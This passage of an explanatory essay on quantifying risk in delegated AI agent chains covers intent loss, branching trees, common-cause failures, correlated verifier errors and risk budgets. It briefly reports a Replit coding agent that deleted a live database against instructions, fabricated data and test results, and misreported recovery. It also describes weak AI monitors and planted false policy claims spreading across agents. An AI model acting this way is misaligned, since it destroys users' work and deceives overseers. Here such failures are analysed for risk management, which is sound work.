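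The formula is right for a backup. If either courier can make the delivery when the other fails to turn up, the delivery fails only when neither turns up. The formula also works if the deployer acts only when both coordinators agree, because both would have to approve a bad instruction. The page suggests a rule of this kind for systems in which some delegates may be hostile. The right formula depends on whether one bad path is enough to cause harm, which a network diagram with trust scores on the arrows doesn't show.

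### Whose trust it is

Multiplying 0.8 by 0.7 also assumes that the two numbers measure the same thing, but the principal and the coordinator each score their own delegate by their own standards. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation, a public record of an agent's past reliability, from trust, a private threshold that each delegator sets for a particular context. They warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A coordinator that has used an executor for a hundred formatting jobs may honestly report a high score that is irrelevant to a bank transfer.

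The problem is worse between companies. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) considers an assistant that passes work to an intake agent at a separate letting agency. The intake agent can't see how the assistant's company arrived at its trust score. The paper argues that a bare trust score is worse than no score if the recipient accepts it without checking, and that a system that can't assess the score for itself should refuse to act on it.

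*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) also multiplies numbers along a chain, but it does so to divide responsibility after an incident. Each delegation has a degree between 0 and 1, and an agent's share is the product of the degrees down to it, times the fraction it did not pass on. With degrees of 0.8 and 0.7, the middle agent's share is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the last agent's is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The paper states that the shares always sum to one, but these sum to 0.8, because the formula leaves out the 0.2 that the top agent kept. Even with that correction, the shares can help to decide who should answer for a loss, but not how large the loss is likely to be, because they sum to one however long the chain is.

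### How intentions get lost

Instructions can get lost or distorted as work passes down a chain. In an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, eighteen people in turn redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous drawing, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used Bartlett's work to explain why firms do not grow without limit. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out, and assumed that losses accumulate from level to level. If 90% of the instructions reach a manager intact and 95% of those reach the worker intact, the worker receives 85.5% of the original instructions.

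If each step preserves a fraction α of the intentions passed down to it, a hierarchy of n levels preserves αⁿ⁻¹ of the intentions at the top. Williamson weighed this loss against the benefit of size. If each manager supervises s people, an extra level multiplies the workforce, and roughly the wage bill, by s, but multiplies useful output by only αs, so wages eventually exceed revenue as levels are added. For example, if each manager supervises ten people and wages under perfect control would take half of the revenue left after other costs, then with α at 90%, profit peaks at seven levels and becomes a loss at eight. With α at 80%, profit peaks at three levels.

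Darapaneni and colleagues apply the same idea to AI agents. If each hop loses a fraction ε of the principal's intent, the share lost after k hops is:

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For ε = 0.03, five hops lose 14.1% and ten lose 26.3%. They call this a conceptual model, and the 3% is an assumption.

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, measured how a single step of delegation affects accuracy. They gave four models from 2025 lists of factual questions, such as the publication years of five books. In one set-up, a single agent searched the web itself. In another, an orchestrator had to pass the questions to separate copies of the same model, which searched and returned only their answers. On facts from before the models' training data ended, both set-ups averaged 77% accuracy. On newer facts, the single agent scored 75% and the orchestrator 66%, or 64% when it could choose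 whether to delegate.

Their examples show how information is lost in both directions between orchestrators and sub-agents. One orchestrator turned a question about a new book, *The Calamity Club*, into a search for a film. Another kept sending sub-agents to a website that blocked them, because the sub-agents never reported the problem. A third received the answer 2016 for a novel's publication year and rejected it in favour of its own guess of 2022. Telling sub-agents to report failed searches helped only a little.

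The hop lost 12% of the correct answers, as accuracy fell from 75% to 66%. That is four times the 3% loss in the illustration. The hop lost none on older facts, so the loss was largest where the orchestrator knew least and most needed help. If every hop lost 12%, five hops would lose 47%, but the experiment covered only one hop and did not test whether losses compound.

### From lost intent to harm

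To include a 14% loss of intent in a risk budget, the principal has to estimate how much more dangerous a delegate becomes when its instructions are wrong. The principal can't treat the loss as a 14% chance of harm, because a garbled instruction may just produce a useless report.

The formula for different kinds of delegate can account for instructions that become garbled as they are passed on. Suppose a delegate with correct instructions has an expected harm of $10, one with garbled instructions has an expected harm of $100, and each engages 0.6 sub-delegates on average. At each hop, 3% of correct instructions become garbled, and garbled instructions stay garbled. Including all the sub-delegates below it, a delegate with garbled instructions has a total expected harm of $100/0.4 = $250. A delegate with correct instructions engages an average of 0.582 sub-delegates with correct instructions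 and 0.018 with garbled ones, so its total is ($10 + 0.018 × $250)/(1 − 0.582), or about $34.70. Without garbling, it would be $25. Garbling 3% of correct instructions per hop therefore raises the total expected harm by 39%, even though most chains here are short.

Like Tomašev and colleagues, Darapaneni and colleagues recommend narrowing authority at each hop. They say this keeps the loss at any hop within the scope of the original grant. That is true for each delegate individually, but their combined losses can still exceed the grant. If an agent with permission to spend $5,000 gives the same permission to ten sub-agents, they can spend $50,000 between them without any one exceeding the original limit, so the limit has to apply to the group's total spending.

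### Whether the loss has to accumulate

The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that errors grow in proportion to the length of the chain, and that effective monitoring can offset them. When losses are small, it hardly matters whether they add or compound. At 3% per hop, adding gives 15% after five hops and 30% after ten, while compounding gives 14.1% and 26.3%. Whether anyone can repair the errors matters much more. In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) reject the idea that errors can be repaired, because a copy cannot be more faithful than its original. But a delegate that can look up the principal's original request, or that understands its purpose, isn't limited to copying. Darapaneni and colleagues similarly say that at least one agent in a chain should check against an independent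 source.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and argue that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. They simulated a manager who needs good information to ask good questions, and needs good questions to get good information. In eight of ten runs of 100 decisions each, control collapsed suddenly and permanently, at an unpredictable time. It also collapsed in the other two when the runs were longer. However, control did not collapse in an earlier version of the model, where the quality of answers rose in proportion to the quality of questions. It collapsed only when they changed the formula to use question quality raised to the power of 1.2. They cite experiments on memory to support the change, but those experiments give no reason to choose 1.2. The simulation shows that collapse is possible under plausible assumptions, which is a much weaker claim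 than the "inevitability" in the paper's title.

Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, traced the loss to a different cause. An employee who knows when the supervisor is watching can slack off the rest of the time. A supervisor who does the same supervises less, so the loss grows from level to level. If employees cannot tell when someone is monitoring them, the number of levels does not limit the firm's size. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that this conclusion needs "brave additional assumptions", and cite Camacho and White (1981), in *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size*, as a mathematical refutation.

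The two sides partly address different problems. Williamson's loss occurs even if everyone shares the same goals, because messages get garbled. Calvo and Wellisz deal with employees who would rather not do the work. In Gooen's terms, garbling is mostly accident risk, and shirking is closer to defection. Unannounced checks can deter a delegate from cutting corners, but they won't clarify instructions it has misunderstood.

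The kind of instruction also matters. In a survey of 215 departments with 2,363 questionnaires, control of outputs passed through three levels of hierarchy with relatively little loss. Control of behaviour, which relies on rules and supervision, showed almost no consistency between levels, apparently because it depended on local conditions. This suggests that a requirement such as "spend no more than $5,000" will survive a long chain better than directions on how to do the work. But the survey measured how managers exercised control, not how much damage followed. Checking outputs also has a well-known gap, because a delegate can deliver exactly what the principal asked for and hide a back door in it.

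### Networks with loops

Departments in large organisations depend on each other in loops. Procurement needs IT's systems, and IT needs procurement to buy its equipment. *Risk Framework for an Organizational System With Major Components* (Hall, Gallagher and Fenn, 2020) compares three methods for tracing risk through such a network. The US Air Force has applied the framework to hypothetical future wars, and the results have informed investment decisions worth billions of dollars.

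The worst-support method passes on to each component only the largest risk among the components it relies on. The reliability method multiplies probabilities. The Leontief method adds up all direct and indirect contributions. It is named after the economist Wassily Leontief, who modelled how a change in one industry affects the others. *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures* had already adapted his equations to infrastructure failures.

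A simplified example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a component has its own risk of 0.1 and depends completely on two others, with risks of 0.2 and 0.3. It then comes to depend on two more, each with a risk of 0.3.

| Method | Two supporting components | Four supporting components |
|---|---|---|
| Worst support | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Reliability | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Leontief | 0.60 | 1.20 |

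These methods closely resemble those for combining trust scores and expected harms. Worst support is the minimum rule, so it also fails to change when two more unreliable components are added. Reliability gives the probability of any failure if failures are independent. The Leontief method uses the recursion from the start of this discussion in another setting, with each component's total equal to its own risk plus its share of the other components' risks. A result of 1.20 is valid as an expected number of failures, though not as a probability.

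Gallagher, Fenn and Hall, in *Evaluating cyclic risk propagation through an organization*, later tested how sensitive the three methods are to their inputs and found the reliability method the most robust. Because the strengths of the dependencies come from expert judgement, this is a good reason to prefer that method when the budget limits the probability of any harm. A budget for expected harm still needs a sum, even if the sum is sensitive to its inputs.

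### When the tree keeps growing

The reliability method needs a list of components, which a growing tree of AI agents does not have. In *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, Molly Wang calculates the probability that a tree of unlimited size causes any harm. Her model counts only activated delegates, which have the authority to do something irreversible.

The *authority reproduction rate*, R, is the average number of sub-delegates with authority that each delegate with authority creates. If a delegate creates three candidates on average and each has a 20% chance of receiving authority, R is 0.6. R has the same role as m in the recursion, but it excludes candidates that stay in the sealed test environment.

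Let p be the probability that a single delegate with authority causes a catastrophe, and let q be the probability that the whole tree causes none. For the tree to be harmless, the delegate at the top must be harmless, and so must the smaller tree below each of its K sub-delegates. Each of those is a copy of the original problem, so:

q = (1 − p) × (average of qᴷ)

Wang proves that the solution behaves in one of three ways, depending on R. For her figures, she assumes that the number of candidates follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. The entry for R = 1 in the last column comes from her approximation for small p.

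| Authority reproduction rate | Probability of any harm, for small p | At p = 0.5% | At p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | About p/(1 − R) | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1 | About √(2p/β) | 9.68% | About 0.45% |
| 1.4 | Never below the chance that the tree grows forever | 51.86% | 51.10% |

When R is below 1, the tree eventually stops growing, and the probability of harm is roughly p times the average number of delegates with authority. For R = 0.6, that average is 2.5. Reducing p by a factor of a hundred therefore reduces the probability of harm from the whole tree by about the same factor.

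When delegates have an average of exactly one sub-delegate each, cutting p by a factor of 100 makes the tree only about ten times safer, because the probability of harm scales with the square root of p. The average of K(K − 1), written β, measures how unevenly the sub-delegates are spread and equals 1 for the Poisson distribution.

When R is above 1, there is some chance that the tree never stops growing. For R = 1.4, that chance is 51.10%. A tree that grows forever contains infinitely many delegates, each with a small chance of causing a catastrophe, so one of them eventually will. At R = 1.4, cutting each delegate's chance of causing a catastrophe 500-fold, from 0.5% to 0.001%, therefore lowers the total probability of harm by less than one percentage point.

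Near the threshold, the expected number of catastrophes becomes much larger than the probability of at least one. At R = 0.6 and p = 0.5%, the two are almost the same, at 1.25% and 1.23%. At R = 1, the expected number is infinite, while the probability of at least one is only 9.68%. Every such tree eventually dies out, and most are small, but the rare large ones are large enough to make the average size infinite. A principal could therefore accept this system under a ceiling on the probability of any harm, but not under a ceiling on expected harm.

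The distribution of sub-delegates also matters. Suppose we replace the Poisson distribution with one in which a delegate grants authority to ten sub-delegates 10% of the time and to none otherwise. R is still 1, but β rises to 9, and the probability of any harm at p = 0.5% falls from 9.68% to about 3.4%. The system looks safer by that measure because its delegates with authority come in large groups, but when something does go wrong, many more of them are likely to be at work.

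Wang describes the model as a diagnostic, not a literal description of agents in use. All her figures are calculations, and she doesn't estimate R for any real system. The model also treats delegates as independent and alike. A defect common to all copies of an AI model would keep the risk above some minimum even when R is below 1.

Real trees are also finite. With R = 1.4 and p = 0.5%, the same equation gives a probability of harm of 3.4% if authority can pass down three levels, 7.5% for five and 28% for ten. With a depth limit, making each delegate safer also greatly reduces the overall risk. Lowering p to 0.001% cuts the probability of harm to about 0.007% in a three-level tree, but leaves it above 51% in an unlimited one.

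Without a depth limit, the principal has to keep R well below 1. If each grant of authority carries a risk of at most r and the limit for the whole tree is δ, then under Wang's formula, R can be at most 1 − r/δ. For r = 0.5% and δ = 2%, the highest acceptable R is 0.75. An agent that creates three candidates on average could then give authority to one in four of them, and an agent that creates thirty could give it to one in forty, because the limit applies only to the product of the two numbers. The rule limits average risk over many tasks, but a single tree can grow much larger than expected, so Wang keeps the shared budget as well.

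## When delegates fail together

A company has ten delegates, each with a 1% chance of losing it $1 million this year. Their total expected harm is $100,000, because average losses add up whether or not the failures are related. But the company's prospects depend heavily on whether the ten fail independently or always fail together because of a single fault.

| Measure, per year | Independent failures | One shared fault |
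|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Probability of any harm | 9.6% | 1% |
| Probability of losing all $10 million | 10⁻²⁰ | 1% |
| Value-at-risk at 5% | $1 million | $0 |
| Conditional value-at-risk, worst 5% | $1.09 million | $2 million |

With independent failures, the company loses money in about one year in ten, and the loss is nearly always $1 million. With the shared fault, it loses $10 million in one year in 100 and nothing in the others. Expected harm is the same in both cases, so a ceiling on it can't distinguish them. The shared fault looks safer under a ceiling on the probability of any harm, or on value-at-risk at 5%, even though the company can lose everything at once. Conditional value-at-risk is higher for the shared fault, but only modestly, because the worst 5% of years includes four loss-free years for every disaster. Over the worst 1% of years, the average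 loss is $1.44 million with independent failures and $10 million with the shared fault.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers call the shared fault a *common cause*. If two pumps each fail 1% of the time and fail independently, both fail 0.01% of the time. But a flood can stop both pumps, and so can a maintenance mistake that a technician repeats on each. The *beta-factor model*, which the nuclear industry has used since the 1970s, splits each component's failure probability p into a common part, βp, and an independent part, (1 − β)p. For small probabilities, the chance that all n components fail is then roughly:

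βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If p is 1% and β is 10%, two pumps both fail about 0.108% of the time. The second pump makes the system nine times safer instead of a hundred. A third pump only lowers the figure to 0.1001%, and adding more pumps cannot bring it below 0.1%.

With the same β, the ten delegates still have an expected harm of about $100,000 and an 8.7% chance of causing any loss. The chance of losing all $10 million is 0.1%, compared with 10⁻²⁰ if failures were independent. Even with a β of 1%, it would be 0.01%, so a rough estimate of β is far better than leaving it out. Engineers estimate β from records of past joint failures, or by judging how different the components are and how well the design separates them. The basic model assumes that a common cause disables every component, and extended versions allow for causes that disable only some.

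Delegates built on the same AI model share many possible causes of failure, including a flaw in the model, an update that changes every copy overnight, and an outage at the provider. Using several providers removes some of these causes, but a misleading document can still affect every delegate that reads it. The value of β also depends on the work. Ten copies that process the same kind of invoice will probably all encounter whatever triggers a shared flaw, while ten copies with unrelated jobs may not.

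A common cause should have its own row in a list of harm modes. With β at 10%, the company would enter a 0.1% chance of a fault that affects all ten delegates and costs $10 million, for an expected harm of $10,000. The expected harm in each delegate's own row falls from $10,000 to $9,000, so the total is still $100,000, but the list includes the $10 million loss.

In *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, Wang gives a formula for the risk from a growing tree of agents that may share a defect. If the defect occurs with probability γ and always causes a catastrophe, and the tree's risk without it is R(p), the total risk is γ + (1 − γ)R(p), which cannot fall below γ. For one of the trees described earlier, R(p) was 0.0025%. A shared defect with a probability of 0.1% raises the total to about 0.1025%, and making every agent a hundred times more reliable would barely reduce it.

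### Verifiers with shared blind spots

Checks have the same weakness as backup pumps. Suppose a verifier always misses 10% of harmful outputs, because it doesn't recognise what is wrong with them, and misses 1% of the rest. It lets through 10% + 90% × 1% = 10.9% of harmful outputs. A test might still measure a miss rate near 1%, since people tend to write test cases about problems they know how to recognise. In the research assistant example, the $100 of expected harm from malicious code would fall to $10.90, not to the $1 implied by a 99% catch rate.

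Adding a second verifier with the same blind spot barely helps. The pair lets through 10% + 90% × 0.01%, or 10.009%. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Quick Reference* instead multiplies the miss rates of successive checks, which gives 10.9% × 10.9%, or about 1.2%. The same page defines an "entanglement tax", the ratio of actual risk to the risk under independence, which could correct the result. But the ratio changes with the number of verifiers, so a principal can't look it up as a constant. It rises from 8.4 for two of these verifiers to 77 for three, because the calculated risk keeps falling while the actual risk stays at about 10%. Estimating the size of the blind spot directly is easier.

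The worst case is when the delegate and the verifier share a mistaken belief, because the delegate will make errors that follow from it and the verifier will approve them.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

Several recent studies measured how often language models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from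 the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

Models may fail together partly because some wrong answers are especially tempting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. Errors also overlap in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The typical range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

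These correlations greatly reduce the value of a panel of verifiers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. He then used a standard formula from survey statistics to work out how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges can't raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

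All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The average judge was wrong on 325, so roughly 16% of its errors were shared by all the other judges. That share roughly corresponds to β for this panel. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges. The items were deliberately ambiguous, and the "correct" label was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. However, by the same formula, human annotators had 5.8 effective votes on these items.

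Correlations between pairs don't determine how often a whole group fails. Three delegates can each fail on half of days, with every pair failing together on a quarter of days, as if they were independent. If either none or exactly two of them fail each day, with the four possible outcomes equally likely, then all three never fail together. If either one or all three fail each day, again with four equally likely outcomes, then all three fail together on a quarter of days.

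*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this in general and measures the difference on 67 models from 21 providers, including some of the strongest available in June 2026. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8%, and any mistakes in the answer key would also count as problems that every model fails.

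Errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different providers than between models from the same one. In Chen's smaller comparison of 15 models, the average correlation on a test of mixed subjects was 0.53 for models from the same provider and 0.46 for models from different providers. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of similarity that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, and finds that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities increase. Kim and colleagues found the same on their leaderboards. In the beta-factor model, this means p falls while β rises. Joint failures, with probability βp, could still become rarer, but backups and verifiers would prevent a smaller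 share of the failures that remain.

Both papers also tested models as judges of other models' answers. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, but the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Kim and colleagues found that judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. A company that uses one model to check another should therefore test the checker on outputs from that delegate, using questions with known answers. Checks that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as running the code or looking up an account number in a database, avoid this problem.

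Shared errors can also add up across principals who have never dealt with each other. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but the rest could not avoid the effects of one model's mistake by applying elsewhere.

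### When one delegate's error reaches the others

Delegates can also fail together when one passes its mistake to another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that an agent will typically accept a flawed input that a human colleague might question, so the error grows from step to step. Two experiments from 2026 led to apparently opposite conclusions about this.

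Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single error in six software frameworks for building teams of agents and tracked how it spread. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, let models revise each other's answers and scored *hallucination* (false or unsupported claims) at each step.

| | Xie and colleagues | Jamshidi and colleagues |
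|---|---|---|
| Error | A plausible but outdated notice about a data source | Whatever the first model got wrong |
| Where it enters | The first agent's instructions | The first agent's answer |
| Subject | A team's working assumptions | Ten topics, such as DNA and black holes |
| Measure | Share of agents relying on the error | Average hallucination score, from 0 to 1 |
| Result | 100% of agents in five of six frameworks | Fell from 0.422 to 0.272 over three agents |

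The fall in the second experiment is partly due to the order of the models. Judging by the averages, GPT-5.3 always went first in the main runs, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and then LLaMA-3-70B. LLaMA had the lowest hallucination score of the three, so the score would probably have fallen even if no agent had corrected another. In a separate comparison of model orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338, clearly below the 0.418 it averaged when it went first. Revision therefore seems to help, though by less than the headline figures suggest.

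As the hallucination score fell along the chain, factual accuracy also fell, from 78.9% to 76.9%. Jamshidi and colleagues tracked claims from one agent to the next and found that 35% were corrected, 7% became worse and 11% disappeared. Deleting a doubtful claim lowers the hallucination score whether or not the claim was true.

The kinds of error involved plausibly explain the remaining disagreement. A model can recognise a false statement about photosynthesis from its training, but it cannot tell whether a company has moved its data, especially when the claim appears in its team's instructions. Another test by Xie and colleagues supports this reading. When they inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely reached the final output, with one exception at 47%. When they presented the claim as company policy or as administrator-verified, it reached the output at least 85% of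 the time in five of the six frameworks. Jamshidi and colleagues also list runs with deliberately inserted errors, which would be the closest comparison, but give no separate results for them.

For a principal, the most dangerous errors are therefore those that later delegates can't check or have been told to obey. The damage also depends on which delegate makes the error. In two frameworks where a central agent directs the others, an error planted in the central agent reached every agent, while an error planted in one of its workers reached only 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other. The list of harm modes should give the same mistake a much larger damage figure if it starts with the central agent.

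Xie and colleagues describe the spread with an epidemic model. An error initially grows if the chance of adopting it from a neighbour, multiplied by a measure of how densely the agents are connected, exceeds the rate at which agents drop it. For five agents that all read each other's messages, that measure is 4. With the values fitted to groups of this kind, the product is 0.37 × 4 = 1.48 and the drop rate is 0.025, so the error spreads almost immediately. The test detects errors that groups reinforce by repeating them. It misses errors that travel down a strict one-way chain, where the measure is zero but an error at the top can still reach everyone below.

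Asking each agent to review its own messages did little to stop the disguised errors. The final output stayed clean in fewer than 20% of runs, probably because each agent had no more information when it reviewed a message than when it wrote it. A separate program that compared each claim with a record of confirmed facts, and blocked contradictions, kept the final output clean in about 90% of runs across all the attacks. For each safe result, it used between 1.7 and 4.5 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process.

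### What "error amplification" measures

Figures from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) seem to show how much each way of organising agents multiplies errors, and they appear widely applicable. The paper compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, with the same computing budget for each. In independent teams, agents worked alone and a program joined their results. In decentralised teams, agents debated with each other. Centralised teams had a coordinator that checked the agents' work, and hybrid teams combined debate with a coordinator.

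| Arrangement | Published error amplification | Tasks failed | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 54.8% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |

The last column, calculated from the average success rates in the paper, shows that independent agents fail 18% more often than a single agent. The published amplification figures measure something different, the extra work caused by coordination failures, as estimated from execution logs. The paper estimates that task failures increase by a factor of roughly 1.1 to 1.3. A principal who multiplied expected harm by 17.2, the published figure for independent agents, would therefore greatly overstate it. The results support checking work before combining it, since the only arrangement without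 cross-checking had the most failures. But a failed task isn't necessarily harmful, so even the last column is only a rough guide to expected harm.

### Errors that cluster in time

A single delegate's failures can also be linked when one mistake creates the conditions for the next. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. It had already fabricated data and test results, and it later wrongly reported that the database could not be recovered.

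In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) tested whether such clustering is common. They built two statistical models of incidents in recorded coding sessions, only one of which took earlier incidents into account. That model made better predictions on 78 sessions not used to build either model, which contained 52 incidents, and on about 9,000 decisions from a different benchmark. The incident labels are provisional, and a hard task could cause several errors without any of them causing the others.

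Clustering doesn't change the expected number of incidents if the average rate is right. But it means more sessions with none and more with several, so an incident is a reason to raise the estimated incident rate for the rest of that session.

### When damages don't add up

So far, two losses of $1 million have cost $2 million. If the combined damage differs from the sum, as with the two copies of the customer records, dependence changes the expected harm as well as the spread of outcomes. For two harm modes with probabilities p₁ and p₂, let p₁₂ be the probability that both occur and d₁₂ the damage when they do. Then:

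expected harm = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + p₁₂(d₁₂ − d₁ − d₂)

The last term corrects the simple sum. It is negative when the damages overlap and positive when they make each other worse.

For example, a company might have $1.5 million in reserve and two delegates that each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million. The company can survive either loss, but both together would bankrupt it and cost the owners $10 million. Adding the delegates' separate expected losses counts a double loss as only $2 million, so the correction is the probability of both losses times the remaining $8 million.

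| Relation between failures | Probability of both | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01% | $20,800 |
| Beta factor of 10% | 0.108% | About $28,600 |
| Always together | 1% | $100,000 |

The simple sum is $20,000 in every row. It is nearly right if the failures are independent and five times too low if they always coincide.

Damages can also interact because repairs take time. Suppose each of ten systems costs $10,000 for every day it is down, and one engineer can restore one system a day. If the systems fail at widely spaced times, each is down for one day and the total loss is $100,000. If all ten fail on the same morning, the last one restored is down for ten days. The systems are then down for a total of 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 days, and the loss is $550,000.

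Listing every combination is impractical, since ten delegates can fail in 1,013 different groups of two or more. It is easier to start from a loss the principal could not survive and ask which events could cause it. For the ten delegates at the start, a company with $1.5 million in reserve goes bankrupt if any two fail in the same year. The chance of that is 0.43% if failures are independent and 0.45% with a beta factor of 10%, so the common cause hardly matters. With $5.5 million in reserve, the company goes bankrupt only if at least six fail. The chance of that is about two in ten billion if failures are independent, but 0.1% with the beta factor, almost all of it from the common cause.

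## Setting a risk budget and dividing it

The company with $1.5 million in reserve knows how large a loss would bankrupt it, which gives it a starting point for a budget. Risk managers call this *risk-bearing capacity*, the amount of risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes it as one method for deciding what risk to accept. But the company still has to decide what chance of bankruptcy to accept, such as 1% or 0.01% a year. Risk-bearing capacity is also a poor guide when the losses fall on customers or neighbours.

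### How regulators chose their numbers

Some industries have official risk limits. Ziosi and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

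The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) spent much of the 1980s working out how to justify such numbers. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), its advisory committee began in 1980 by comparing nuclear power with coal. Pollution from a coal plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. For a nuclear plant with the same output, the advisers proposed a limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two.

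They also wanted large accidents to count for more than their share of deaths, and proposed a coefficient of 1.2. If the coefficient is an exponent on the number of deaths, one accident with 1,000 deaths counts as much as about 4,000 accidents with one death each. A company could weight its damages the same way. The clerk and the treasurer described earlier each have an expected harm of $100 a year, but with this exponent the treasurer's rare $100,000 loss would use 2.5 times as much of the budget as the clerk's frequent $1,000 mistakes.

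The NRC's final policy of 1986 instead compares a plant's risk with the risks that people living nearby already face. A plant should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of accidental death and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. If 50 in 100,000 people die in accidents each year, the plant may add a yearly risk of accidental death of at most one in two million. The NRC chose 0.1% because it was low enough that neighbours would have no special concern about the plant.

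Either comparison could produce a budget for delegation. Suppose a company already loses $1 million a year to errors, theft and outages. A 0.1% rule would allow all its delegates together $1,000 a year in expected harm, which is probably too strict, since many delegates replace people whose mistakes are part of that $1 million. A more useful comparison is with another way of doing the same job, as the advisers did with coal. By that standard, Gooen's research assistant, whose expected harm is $1,770 a month, is too risky if a human analyst's would be $500. The assistant was still cheaper overall, so a limit that ignores benefits can rule out the better option.

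In 1985 the advisers also supported the principle that no single issue should account for more than about 10% of any objective. With Gooen's budget of $2,000 a month, this would cap each harm mode at $200, so buggy code at $1,000 and excessive permissions at $500 would both be too high. The rule limits how much one bad estimate can affect the total. If the true figure is three times the estimate, a harm mode estimated at $200 adds $400 to the total, while one estimated at $1,000 adds $2,000, as much as the whole budget.

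### Thresholds for AI

Developers of the most capable AI systems rarely set limits of this kind. According to Ziosi and colleagues, they mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of performance at which a model needs particular safeguards. Such a threshold doesn't specify a probability or an amount of damage, so a principal can't divide it among delegates or use it to decide whether ten systems that are each below the threshold are acceptable together.

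Many developers also use *marginal risk*, the difference between a model's risk and a baseline such as human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a moving baseline can hide growth in total risk. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, risk can reach about 2.6 times its original level after ten releases, even though every release stayed within the limit.

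*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) instead defines limits by the likelihood and severity of harm, to be used alongside other criteria. One such limit is a line on a graph of how often accidents happen against how many people they kill, which sets a ceiling on Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve. A company could allow a 10% yearly chance of losing $1,000 or more, but only a 0.01% chance of losing $100,000 or more. The clerk would meet both limits, but the treasurer would exceed the second, with a 0.1% chance of the larger loss.

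### The comparison with a nuclear plant

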